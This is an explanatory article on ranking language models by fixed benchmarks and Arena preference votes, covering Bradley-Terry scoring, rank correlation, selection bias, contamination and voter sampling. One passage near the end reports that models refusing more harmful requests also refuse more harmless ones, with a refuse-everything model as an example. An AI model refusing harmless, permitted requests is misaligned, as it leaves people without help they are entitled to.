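# Ranking AI models with both human preference votes and fixed benchmarks: the case for it and how far the two agree

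## How fixed tests and human votes each rank models

People who build, buy or study large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compare them in two main ways. They can give every model the same benchmark, a fixed test with a set list of tasks and a set scoring rule, and rank the models by score. Or they can show people two models' answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and rank the models from many such votes. The best-known collection of votes comes from Arena, a public website that opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and was later called LMArena. Some evaluators want both kinds of ranking, mainly because a test with an answer key measures correctness while a vote records which answer someone liked.

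### From test item to ranking

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has been one of the most widely used fixed tests. It has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question, which the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka works through in code, asks how many ways there are to put four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes. The options are A) 7, B) 11, C) 16 and D) 8. The answer is D, because each ball can go into either box, which makes 16 arrangements, but only half of those are different when the boxes can't be told apart.

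The evaluator's program pastes each question and its options into a prompt ending in "Answer:", lets the model write a few word fragments, and compares the first A, B, C or D in the output with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A model that gets 14,000 of 16,000 questions right scores 87.5%, while guessing randomly among the four options would score about 25%. The evaluator then ranks the models by accuracy.

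A model's score can depend on small decisions in the scoring rule. Raschka's code, which he simplified for teaching, accepts letters in either case, so a reply that began "The answer is D" would be scored as A because the program would stop at the "a" in "answer". Other evaluators ignore the written reply and check which option the model gives the highest probability. Two teams can therefore both report an MMLU score but have measured slightly different things. The test is fixed in the sense that one team applies the same rule to every model it compares.

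Programming tests replace the answer key with a program that runs the model's code. For example, an item might ask for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The evaluator runs the model's function on lists that the prompt did not show. For the list 3, 9, 9, 4, the function should return 4, but a careless solution that sorts the list in descending order and takes the second entry will return 9 and fail. The item usually counts as solved only if every output is right, even if the code is ugly, and the model's score is the share of items solved. HumanEval, an older and well-known set of short programming problems, works this way. Raschka calls the checking program a verifier and notes that the method suits only fields where software can settle the answer, chiefly mathematics and code.

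Test scores also have sampling error, although evaluators often leave it out. Assuming the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 87.5% on 16,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point. For the same score on the 270 questions of MMLU's high-school mathematics subset, the margin is about four points.

### From vote to score

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for the answer they prefer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. It then draws new models for the next prompt. In *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that undecided visitors can choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until they can pick a winner. They chose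 comparisons over scores out of ten because thousands of strangers would be unlikely to share one scoring standard.

Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also discard conversations that mention a model or company by name. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the public board, and typically collects more.

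Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind contests, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The prompts in these contests are longer and harder than in its usual ones, and more of them involve coding. The votes also had two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also supplied the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates each bias and removes it from the scores, as it can for the effects of answer length and formatting.

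To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry score for each model. These are numbers chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The base of 10 and the 400 come from Elo, the chess rating system, which Arena used when it opened (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023, by LMSYS, the academic group that started the site). Elo adjusts two ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more and the order of play affects the result. That suits chess players, who improve or decline, but a language model mostly stays the same once released. Because of this, and because Arena has the whole history of votes, it switched in December 2023 to a Bradley–Terry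 fit, which uses all the votes at once (LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update, 2023). The fit finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

With two models, one can do the fit by hand. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and 400 × log10(1.5) puts it about 70 points ahead. If B also beats model C by 60 to 40, A is about 141 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. This is how Arena can rank many models without collecting votes on every pair.

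Giving each model a single score assumes that all the models can be ranked on one scale. But preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each by 60 to 40 over the same number of votes. The fit then gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair split 60 to 40. Chiang and colleagues point out that one can still calculate sound margins of error for the scores when the assumption fails. But the scores are then a summary of the votes, and may predict particular pairings badly.

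Only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. Arena adds 1,000 to put its scores in the familiar chess range and calls the rescaling purely cosmetic. A model's Bradley–Terry score also depends on which other models are ranked, because a new model's votes enter the joint fit and can slightly change the other models' scores, whereas testing a new model on MMLU doesn't affect the accuracy of the others.

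### How close the leading models are

In the Arena text table for the week ending 6 September 2026, reproduced in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on a Chinese technology news site, Claude Fable 5 came first with 1507 points and Muse Spark 1.1 came tenth with 1492. With a gap of 15 points, the first-place model should win roughly 52% of votes against the tenth-place model, since 1/(1 + 10^(−15/400)) ≈ 0.522.

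Both scores had a margin of plus or minus 5 points, so their intervals do not overlap. The lead is probably real, but it is very small. A reader who sees only the ranks "first" and "tenth" can't tell either of these things.

By late November new models had taken the top five places, and scores were still close. The scores and votes below come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for 23 to 29 November, and the last column is calculated with the formula above. The word in brackets is the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

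| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
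| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

Arena shows this uncertainty by publishing a "rank spread" beside each model's place. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Claude Opus 4.7 is in tenth place with an interval of 1497 to 1505, but only three models (Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder) have intervals entirely above that, so it could be fourth.

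Votes separate models more clearly on some kinds of work. On Arena's web-development board for the same week, where visitors judge working pages, the top ten models scored from 1822 down to 1745. With that gap, the leader should win about 61% of votes against the tenth-placed model. The order also differs between boards. Claude Fable 5.2, run with different reasoning settings on each board, came first in web development and eighth on text, while Gemini 4 Carbon came first on text and fourth in web development. Any comparison between votes and a test therefore has to specify which board the votes come from.

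### Comparing two orders

Agreement here means how closely human votes and fixed tests order the same set of models. Researchers usually measure it with a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the two common versions.

In a simple example, votes rank five models, A to E, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and tests rank them as 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's rho uses the difference between each model's two ranks. The squares of these differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. With n models, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Kendall's tau uses pairs of models instead. Five models make ten pairs, and votes and tests put eight of them in the same order and two (A with B, D with E) in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

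Either figure looks like decent agreement, yet A ranks first in the votes and B ranks first in the tests. If the tests instead ranked the models 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, A would come first under both methods, but rho would fall to 0.7 and tau would stay at 0.6. This is because a rank correlation measures agreement across the whole list, although most buyers care about the top of it.

Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps between models. Swapping two neighbours one point apart lowers the correlation as much as swapping two neighbours a hundred points apart, so when scores are as close as they are on Arena's text board, much of the disagreement may be noise. With few models, a fairly high correlation can also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible ways to order five models, 14 (about 12%) have a tau of 0.6 or more against any given order.

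### Validity and reliability

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated with new voters, prompts or test items. It is valid if it captures what people use it to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a grading program that misreads "The answer is D" as an A will make the same mistake on every run, so its score will be repeatable but wrong.

Independent repeats of a ranking are rarer than they appear. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for 16 to 22 November, one week before the table above, gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1527, Gemini 4 Argon 1520 and Claude Opus 4.7 1501, the same scores as in the later table. But Carbon had 4,262 votes in the earlier week and 4,255 in the later one, and the scores barely moved because the votes were largely the same. A real check on reliability would be to score the models separately using two separate groups of voters and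 prompts, then compare the rankings.

The validity of a score depends on how it is used. An MMLU score is reasonable evidence of what a model knows. Raschka considers a low score a useful warning of gaps in knowledge, but a high score no guarantee that the model will work well in practice, since choosing among four options is not much like writing a report. An Arena score is good evidence of what Arena's visitors prefer, almost by definition. IT之家 reminds its readers every week that the leaderboard reflects subjective preference and not absolute ability. Testing whether those preferences also predict which model will do a particular job well requires outcome measures, which record what happened when people used the model, such as whether a task was completed or a code change accepted.

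Agreement between votes and tests is evidence about their reliability and validity, but it doesn't settle either. Noise in one measure lowers the correlation even if both track the same quality, so agreement may be low only because there were too few votes or test items. If agreement is high, both measures may be valid, or both may reward the same irrelevant trait.

### LLM judges

Many evaluations use a language model to mark answers, so they don't fit neatly under either fixed tests or human votes. An LLM judge scores another model's answer, often using a grading guide and a reference answer, or chooses between two answers. LLM judges are one source of automatic scores, which come from a rule, a trained metric or another model instead of a person.

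Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by whether their questions are fixed or fresh and by whether an answer key or human preference decides the result. MMLU has fixed questions and an answer key, while weekly programming contests have fresh questions and an answer key. Arena has fresh questions and uses human preference. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two early evaluations that relied on LLM judges, have fixed sets of open-ended questions and use a model such as GPT-4 to approximate human preference. They are repeatable like other fixed tests, but are meant to measure the same thing as human votes.

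An LLM judge can resemble a fixed test or a human voter, depending on its instructions. If it checks answers against a reference, it works roughly like an answer key, with more tolerance for wording. If it guesses which of two answers a person would prefer, it stands in for a voter, and its verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match real voters' choices. Arena has begun to use LLM judges for some narrow factual decisions. Since 12 October 2026, one has decided whether a failed computer command on the site's leaderboard for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) was the agent's mistake. Arena made this change because its earlier, simpler rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures.

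### Three things called "hybrid"

Evaluators use "hybrid" for at least three different practices, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

The most modest way to use both votes and tests is to report them side by side. Developers already do this when they announce a model with its benchmark scores and Arena rank. Nobody then has to decide how many points of accuracy a vote is worth. In the five-model example, the reader would see that A does better in the votes and B on the tests, and would have to choose between them.

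An evaluator who merges both into one ranking makes that choice for the reader. The result is a composite score, a weighted sum of several measures, and the weights can decide which model wins. In the example, averaging the two ranks with equal weight leaves A and B tied at 1.5, but A wins if votes get slightly more weight and B wins if tests do. Descriptions of rankings don't always make clear whether the evaluator has merged anything. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, on 14 July 2026 the site added a feature called Factuality that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as human preference, which could describe either two separate columns or one combined ranking.

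The remaining practice uses automatic scores to supplement a small set of human judgements. The evaluator wants to measure only what people prefer, but human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on past votes to predict which answers people will like. For images, Arena trained a reward model on more than three million pairs, and it aims to rank a new model on the day of its release, before the votes have come in. Such predictions can be wrong in a consistent direction, for instance if a new model writes in a style that past voters never saw. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that corrects for this. People judge a small random sample of the automatically scored answers, and the evaluator measures how far off the scores were on that sample and adjusts the estimate for the whole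 set by that amount. This keeps the estimate unbiased even when the automatic scores are poor.

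## Whether to use both: arguments and objections

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who built Chatbot Arena, presented it as an addition to fixed tests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), they recommended using standardised benchmarks such as MMLU to measure a model's core abilities, and preference benchmarks to measure how well it serves people in open-ended conversation. They had noticed that users strongly preferred chatbots trained on example conversations to the raw models they were built from, although the two scored almost the same on MMLU.

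In one of their examples, they gave two models an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds. The models were LLaMA-13B, a raw model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, a chatbot the team had made by training LLaMA further. Both answered correctly that the money supply grows. When they then asked for three ways this affects daily life, LLaMA listed three near-identical phrases about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna explained effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

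The team then scored several models derived from LLaMA on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 graded each MT-Bench answer out of ten.

| Model | Extra training | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0% | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | full set of conversations | 47.1% | 6.00 |
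| Vicuna-13B | full set of conversations | 52.1% | 6.39 |

Training LLaMA-7B on 3,000 conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score but added only about two points on MMLU. Training it on 77 times as much text produced a model that scored ten points higher on MMLU than this lightly trained Vicuna-7B, but almost no higher on MT-Bench. The two benchmarks also rank LLaMA-13B and the lightly trained Vicuna-7B in opposite orders, with a wide gap between the models on each.

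These models are long obsolete, and the MT-Bench column contains grades from an LLM judge rather than human votes. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because it usually agreed with people, but they also say the small training set taught Vicuna a style that GPT-4 prefers. The table is good evidence that correctness and judged preference can change independently, but weaker evidence about how people would have voted.

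### What each kind misses

Vicuna's winning answer about bonds wrongly said that rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Buying bonds raises their price, which normally lowers interest rates. GPT-4's evaluation described the answer as relevant and accurate. A human voter who knew little economics would probably have preferred it too, and it was the more helpful of the two answers. But a test question on interest rates would have revealed the error.

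Fixed tests miss qualities that have no answer key, such as whether an explanation suits the person who asked or whether the model copes with a vague request. Voters can't judge what they never ask about, or what would take longer to check than they are willing to spend. Singh, Nan and colleagues noted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or a few pages of text. So its voters had little chance to find out how models handle a whole book.

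That mattered for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. A version of it came second on Arena. But The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Maverick got 28.1% on a fixed test of understanding long stories, run by the fiction site Fiction.live, at a length of 120,000 tokens (word fragments). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. Someone who wanted a model to read long contracts would have learnt more from that test than from Arena votes.

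This argument for reporting both is fairly safe because it requires no assumption about how accurate either measure is. It is not a reason to merge them into one number.

### Whether the errors cancel

A case for merging them is that their errors may partly cancel. Suppose votes and tests each estimate a model's quality with an error whose standard deviation is 10 points. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the average of the two estimates has an error with a standard deviation of

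10 × √((1 + r)/2)

If the errors in two measures each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the errors are independent (r = 0), which is a worthwhile improvement. With r = 0.8 it is 9.5 points, which hardly justifies paying for a second measure. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that both measures share. If a developer has tuned a model to both Arena's prompts and the test's questions, and this raises each score by 5 points, the average is also 5 points too high.

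The calculation also assumes that votes and tests estimate the same quality, whereas the argument from gaps assumes that they measure different ones. To the extent that they do measure different qualities, their average is not a more accurate estimate of either. Someone who favours averaging could reply that a general ability raises a model's scores on both, and that the average estimates this ability better. That may be true, but a buyer who cares mainly about correctness, or mainly about what users like, needs an estimate of that quality rather than of general ability.

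There is some indirect evidence on how far errors are shared. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 fixed tests of ability and safety. They dropped four tests on which the best model barely beat the middling ones and four with formatting problems, then calculated how similarly each pair of remaining tests ranked the models. If the tests measure what their makers intended, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a reading-comprehension test.

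For the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), the researchers compared how well a shared concept and a shared format predicted that two tests would rank models alike. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched exactly to a key, and free answers marked by an LLM judge. Format was the better predictor, with a regression coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When the researchers distinguished only between tests with an LLM judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. Tests of social bias followed a similar pattern. A test's results for gender resembled its own results for race more than they resembled another test's results for gender.

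A second multiple-choice test may therefore repeat many of the first one's errors, and a measure in a different format should add more information. This suggests that votes would complement a fixed test well, but it is only an inference, because Desai and colleagues excluded every test that needed human scoring. Their result also counts against part of the 2023 proposal. If one LLM judge replaces the voters and another marks the fixed test, the two scores may agree because they share a format.

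### Picking the best of many variants

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions, gets a score for each, and publishes only the highest. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the published score will on average be about two standard errors too high, even though each measurement was unbiased. A model with about 4,000 votes on Arena has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so its standard error is about 5 points and the expected inflation is about 10.

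The number 27 is the count of unreleased Meta models that Singh and colleagues found under test on Arena shortly before Llama 4 came out. They also found 10 from Google. They combined records of two million votes with a sample they collected from the site in early 2025. Arena let developers try models under anonymous labels and listed only the ones the developers later released. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose that they began the audit after their own experience of submitting models.

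The Leaderboard Illusion describes a test of how much Arena scores vary by chance, in which the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, was entered twice under different labels. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked in between. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way on each score, overlap. Arena is right about the noise, since with margins that wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer can benefit from that noise by entering a model twice and publishing only the higher score.

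The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are hard to reconcile. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulation assumed scores vary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's side, adds that the simulation mixes two effects. A developer who tests many variants may find one that is truly better, which a good leaderboard should help with, or one that merely got a lucky score.

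Arena simulated testing identical variants, so any gain from picking the highest scorer was luck. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, that gain was about 11 points. A simple calculation gives the same result, since the highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high and each standard error is about 5 points. Arena calls the gain minimal, and it does raise the expected win rate only from 50% to 51.6%. But it can move a model several places, since 11 points separated third place from tenth on the text leaderboard in late November 2026.

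Arena also argues that the luck disappears as new people vote, but its effect shrinks only gradually. If the earlier votes still count toward the score, the inflation halves once there are as many new votes as earlier ones, and falls to a quarter once there are three times as many. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any developer can still test several unreleased variants, subject to capacity. Arena marks the score as preliminary until the released model has collected "enough fresh votes", but doesn't give a number. Readers can avoid the worst of the inflation by ignoring preliminary scores.

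A fixed benchmark has no new votes coming in to correct a lucky score. Luck matters even if no one tests variants in private, because the model that ranks first among many close rivals has probably benefited from it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect by drawing many smaller random sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models on each. It measures how far each winner's score on its set exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark, then scales the result to the benchmark's actual size.

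They applied this to a snapshot of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were close enough to belong in the leading group. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated luck in first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The winner's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the corrected score by 0.73.

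Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before luck alone might explain a published lead. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so picking the best of 27 inflates the score less than picking the best of 27 independent tries. In their examples, a developer who tried 27 variants would need the same lead to rule out luck as one who made between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how alike the variants were. The figure of two standard errors is therefore towards the top of the likely range.

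Most leads between adjacent models are too small to show which model is better. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was within the noise, even assuming no selection.

Selection is also where a second measure can help most. If a developer chooses the best of 27 equal variants by votes, the winner's vote score is two standard errors too high. Its score on a fixed test isn't inflated if the test's errors are independent of the errors in the votes, because luck on the test played no part in the choice. If the two sets of errors correlate at 0.8, the test score is 1.6 standard errors too high.

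This protection works only if the developer selects variants by just one of the two measures. With errors of 10 points on each scale, choosing by votes alone makes the average of votes and tests about 10 points too high. A developer who expects customers to look at that average can instead choose the variant with the best average, which makes the average about 14 points too high.

### Training towards a leaderboard

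Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular measure. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small Cohere model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena conversations. Each copy then answered ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 hard prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. MMLU scores barely moved, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

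They argue that large companies had the most to gain. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, because their models appeared in so many contests. Old prompts were also a good guide to new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't directly measure gains on Arena itself. That limits what can be concluded from the 112% figure, but an automatic test built from Arena's prompts is reasonable evidence of which way votes would move.

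It is harder to tell whether the gain was real. The model's score doubled on ArenaHard but stayed flat on MMLU, which Singh and colleagues interpreted as overfitting, meaning that the model had learnt the peculiarities of one test. The lightly trained Vicuna-7B showed much the same pattern, but Zheng and colleagues took it as evidence that people value something MMLU doesn't measure. Both interpretations fit both sets of results. A model trained on Arena conversations may have become better at the kinds of request Arena's visitors make, or it may only have learnt to impress the judge. Comparing votes with tests reveals the gap, but only outcome measures could show which explanation is right.

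The release of Llama 4 was a clearer case. The Maverick version that came second on Arena was an "experimental chat version", different from the one Meta released. It wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji, and fell to fifth place when Arena adjusted for style. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. The released version ranked 32nd a few days later, though The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models' scores were often very close.

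From the start, Maverick had ranked lower than second on fixed tests. The research firm Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, behind the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 with 53. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of release on a similar index. The boards covered different models, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but a reader who saw them together would have had good reason to examine the Arena result more closely.

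The fixed tests had problems too. Artificial Analysis soon revised its scoring to accept replies in the form "The best answer is A", and Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 points. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Votes and test scores can be checked against each other only if both come from the same version of the model.

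### Leaked and worn-out tests

Fixed tests also become less useful with age because their questions or answers can get into a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it lets the model remember a solution instead of working it out. Researchers have looked for it by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe this experiment and a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is reliable in all circumstances.

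OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, for two reasons. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct solutions. The share of flawed problems in the whole test is probably lower, because OpenAI picked ones that a model had failed. Leading models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. A statistical correction of 0.9 points to the leaders' scores can't fix the flawed problems or the memorised solutions, because it depends on the problems and their checks being sound.

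Saturation is a simpler problem. When the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer rank them. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles), 0% on its harder successor ARC-AGI-2, and 73% on MATH Level 5 (competition math problems). Epoch AI now lists best scores of 99%, 96% and 98% on these tests.

Human votes avoid some of the problems with fixed benchmarks because most prompts are new and voters compare two answers, so there is no maximum score to reach. But voters may be unable to tell two expert-level answers apart, and may then choose based on something less important, such as presentation. People can also vote dishonestly to push a favoured model up or a rival down.

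Votes and tests tend to fail for different reasons, which supports using both, since a gap between the two suggests what an evaluator should check. If a model does much better on an old public test than in votes, the test's answers may have been in its training data. When a model does much better in votes than on tests, voters may simply like its style.

### What each costs

Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. A public site can collect votes for free, as Chatbot Arena did with around 30,000 in its first month, but few organisations have enough willing visitors to do the same.

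The closer two models are, the more votes it takes to rank them. A 15-point lead on Arena corresponds to winning 52.2% of votes. About 2,000 decided votes give a 95% margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, just enough to distinguish that result from an even split. A lead half as large requires about 8,000 votes. Each new model also needs its own votes.

Tests become more precise at the same slow rate, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. But once someone has written the tasks, every later model can take them. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips to run their 53 models on 56 tests, or an average of about 20 hours per model. The large costs come at the start, when experts write and check the questions, and again whenever contamination or saturation forces them to write new ones.

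An evaluator with 20 candidate models and a small budget could use benchmarks to choose four finalists, then pay for human votes only on those. This is sensible if the benchmarks cover a real requirement, such as accurate answers about medicines, but risky if they are only a general filter. In the 2023 table, a cut-off of 40% on MMLU would have kept LLaMA-13B and removed the lightly trained Vicuna-7B, which did far better at conversation.

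### Objections to using both

Combining votes and benchmarks won't help if neither captures what a buyer needs, and adding a second measure may make the ranking less accurate. Suppose the two measures have independent errors, with a standard deviation of 10 points for one and 20 for the other. The error of their simple average has a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so the buyer would do better to use the more accurate measure alone. Giving that measure more weight would fix this, but the evaluator has to know which one it is.

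A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, a model might read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. Someone who added BBQ to a set of reasoning tests to cover fairness might therefore mostly be measuring reasoning again.

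This objection is sound against the claim that a combined score must be more valid than its parts, but it is much weaker against using one measure to question the other. Neither Maverick's Arena rank nor its test scores validly measured its overall quality, but the difference between them was still informative.

Combining votes and tests into one score can also hide disagreement between them. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so ranking models by how well they handle one kind roughly reverses their ranking on the other. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, for an average of 50. A model that refuses nothing also averages 50, as does one that makes the right choice half the time on both, yet customers would find the three very different. Averaging votes and tests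 can likewise give similar scores to a charming model that makes mistakes and a blunt one that doesn't.

The obvious reply is to publish the separate scores as well, which requires no further testing. That solves the problem for readers who look at them, but many will read only the combined rank. An evaluator who publishes a combined rank should therefore at least point out the models whose two scores are far apart.

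Finally, one measure suited to the purpose may be better than two general ones. A company that wants a model to sort insurance claims can take 500 old claims with known outcomes and count how many each model sorts correctly. Arena votes would add little, because the company's customers will never read the model's prose. Users judge a companion app by whether they enjoy the conversation, so their votes are the natural measure and MMLU is mostly irrelevant. The Decoder similarly concluded from the Llama 4 affair that the most useful benchmark is performance on the tasks one cares about.

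Where such a measure exists, this objection seems right, and a second measure is worth adding only if some plausible result would change the decision. For the insurer, a vote by claims staff might change it if two models were equally accurate but one explained its decisions more clearly. The case for using both is stronger for general assistants, because no single test covers what millions of people will ask them. It is even stronger when developers are competing on one of the leaderboards, because a score they haven't been trying to raise is less likely to be inflated.

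## Choosing the voters, the prompts and the tests

An Arena score measures what Arena's visitors prefer when they write their own prompts. Someone who collects votes for another purpose can choose both the voters and the prompts. The choice of voters comes first, because in most voting schemes the voters also write the prompts.

### Open sites, recruited samples and experts

An open website gathers votes cheaply from anyone who visits. The French government's site, compar:IA, doesn't require an account. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between its public launch in October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of its prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% in a public set of a million conversations from Arena's founders. A French school choosing an assistant therefore has good reason to look at compar:IA before Arena.

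But the visitors select themselves. Nearly a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education. Termignon and colleagues suspect this reflects heavy use in schools, and they expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills course. If those students vote differently from earlier visitors, the ranking will change even if the models stay the same. The site has no user accounts, so its operators can't weight votes by age or tell whether a hundred votes came from one person. They describe the ranking as indicative, and its role as exploratory and educational.

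Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also limits how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about a tenth of all votes. These filters catch careless voting and repetition, but they don't make the remaining voters representative of other people.

Registration at least shows who is voting. Scale AI, a data company, runs a leaderboard called Showdown, on which verified users of its chat application compare two answers mid-conversation. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 58% of these users were aged 18 to 34, 7% were 55 or older, and 89% had a college degree. If a model won 60% of votes from people under 55 and 45% from older people, it would win about 59% overall with Showdown's mix of ages, but 55% in a population where a third of people are 55 or older.

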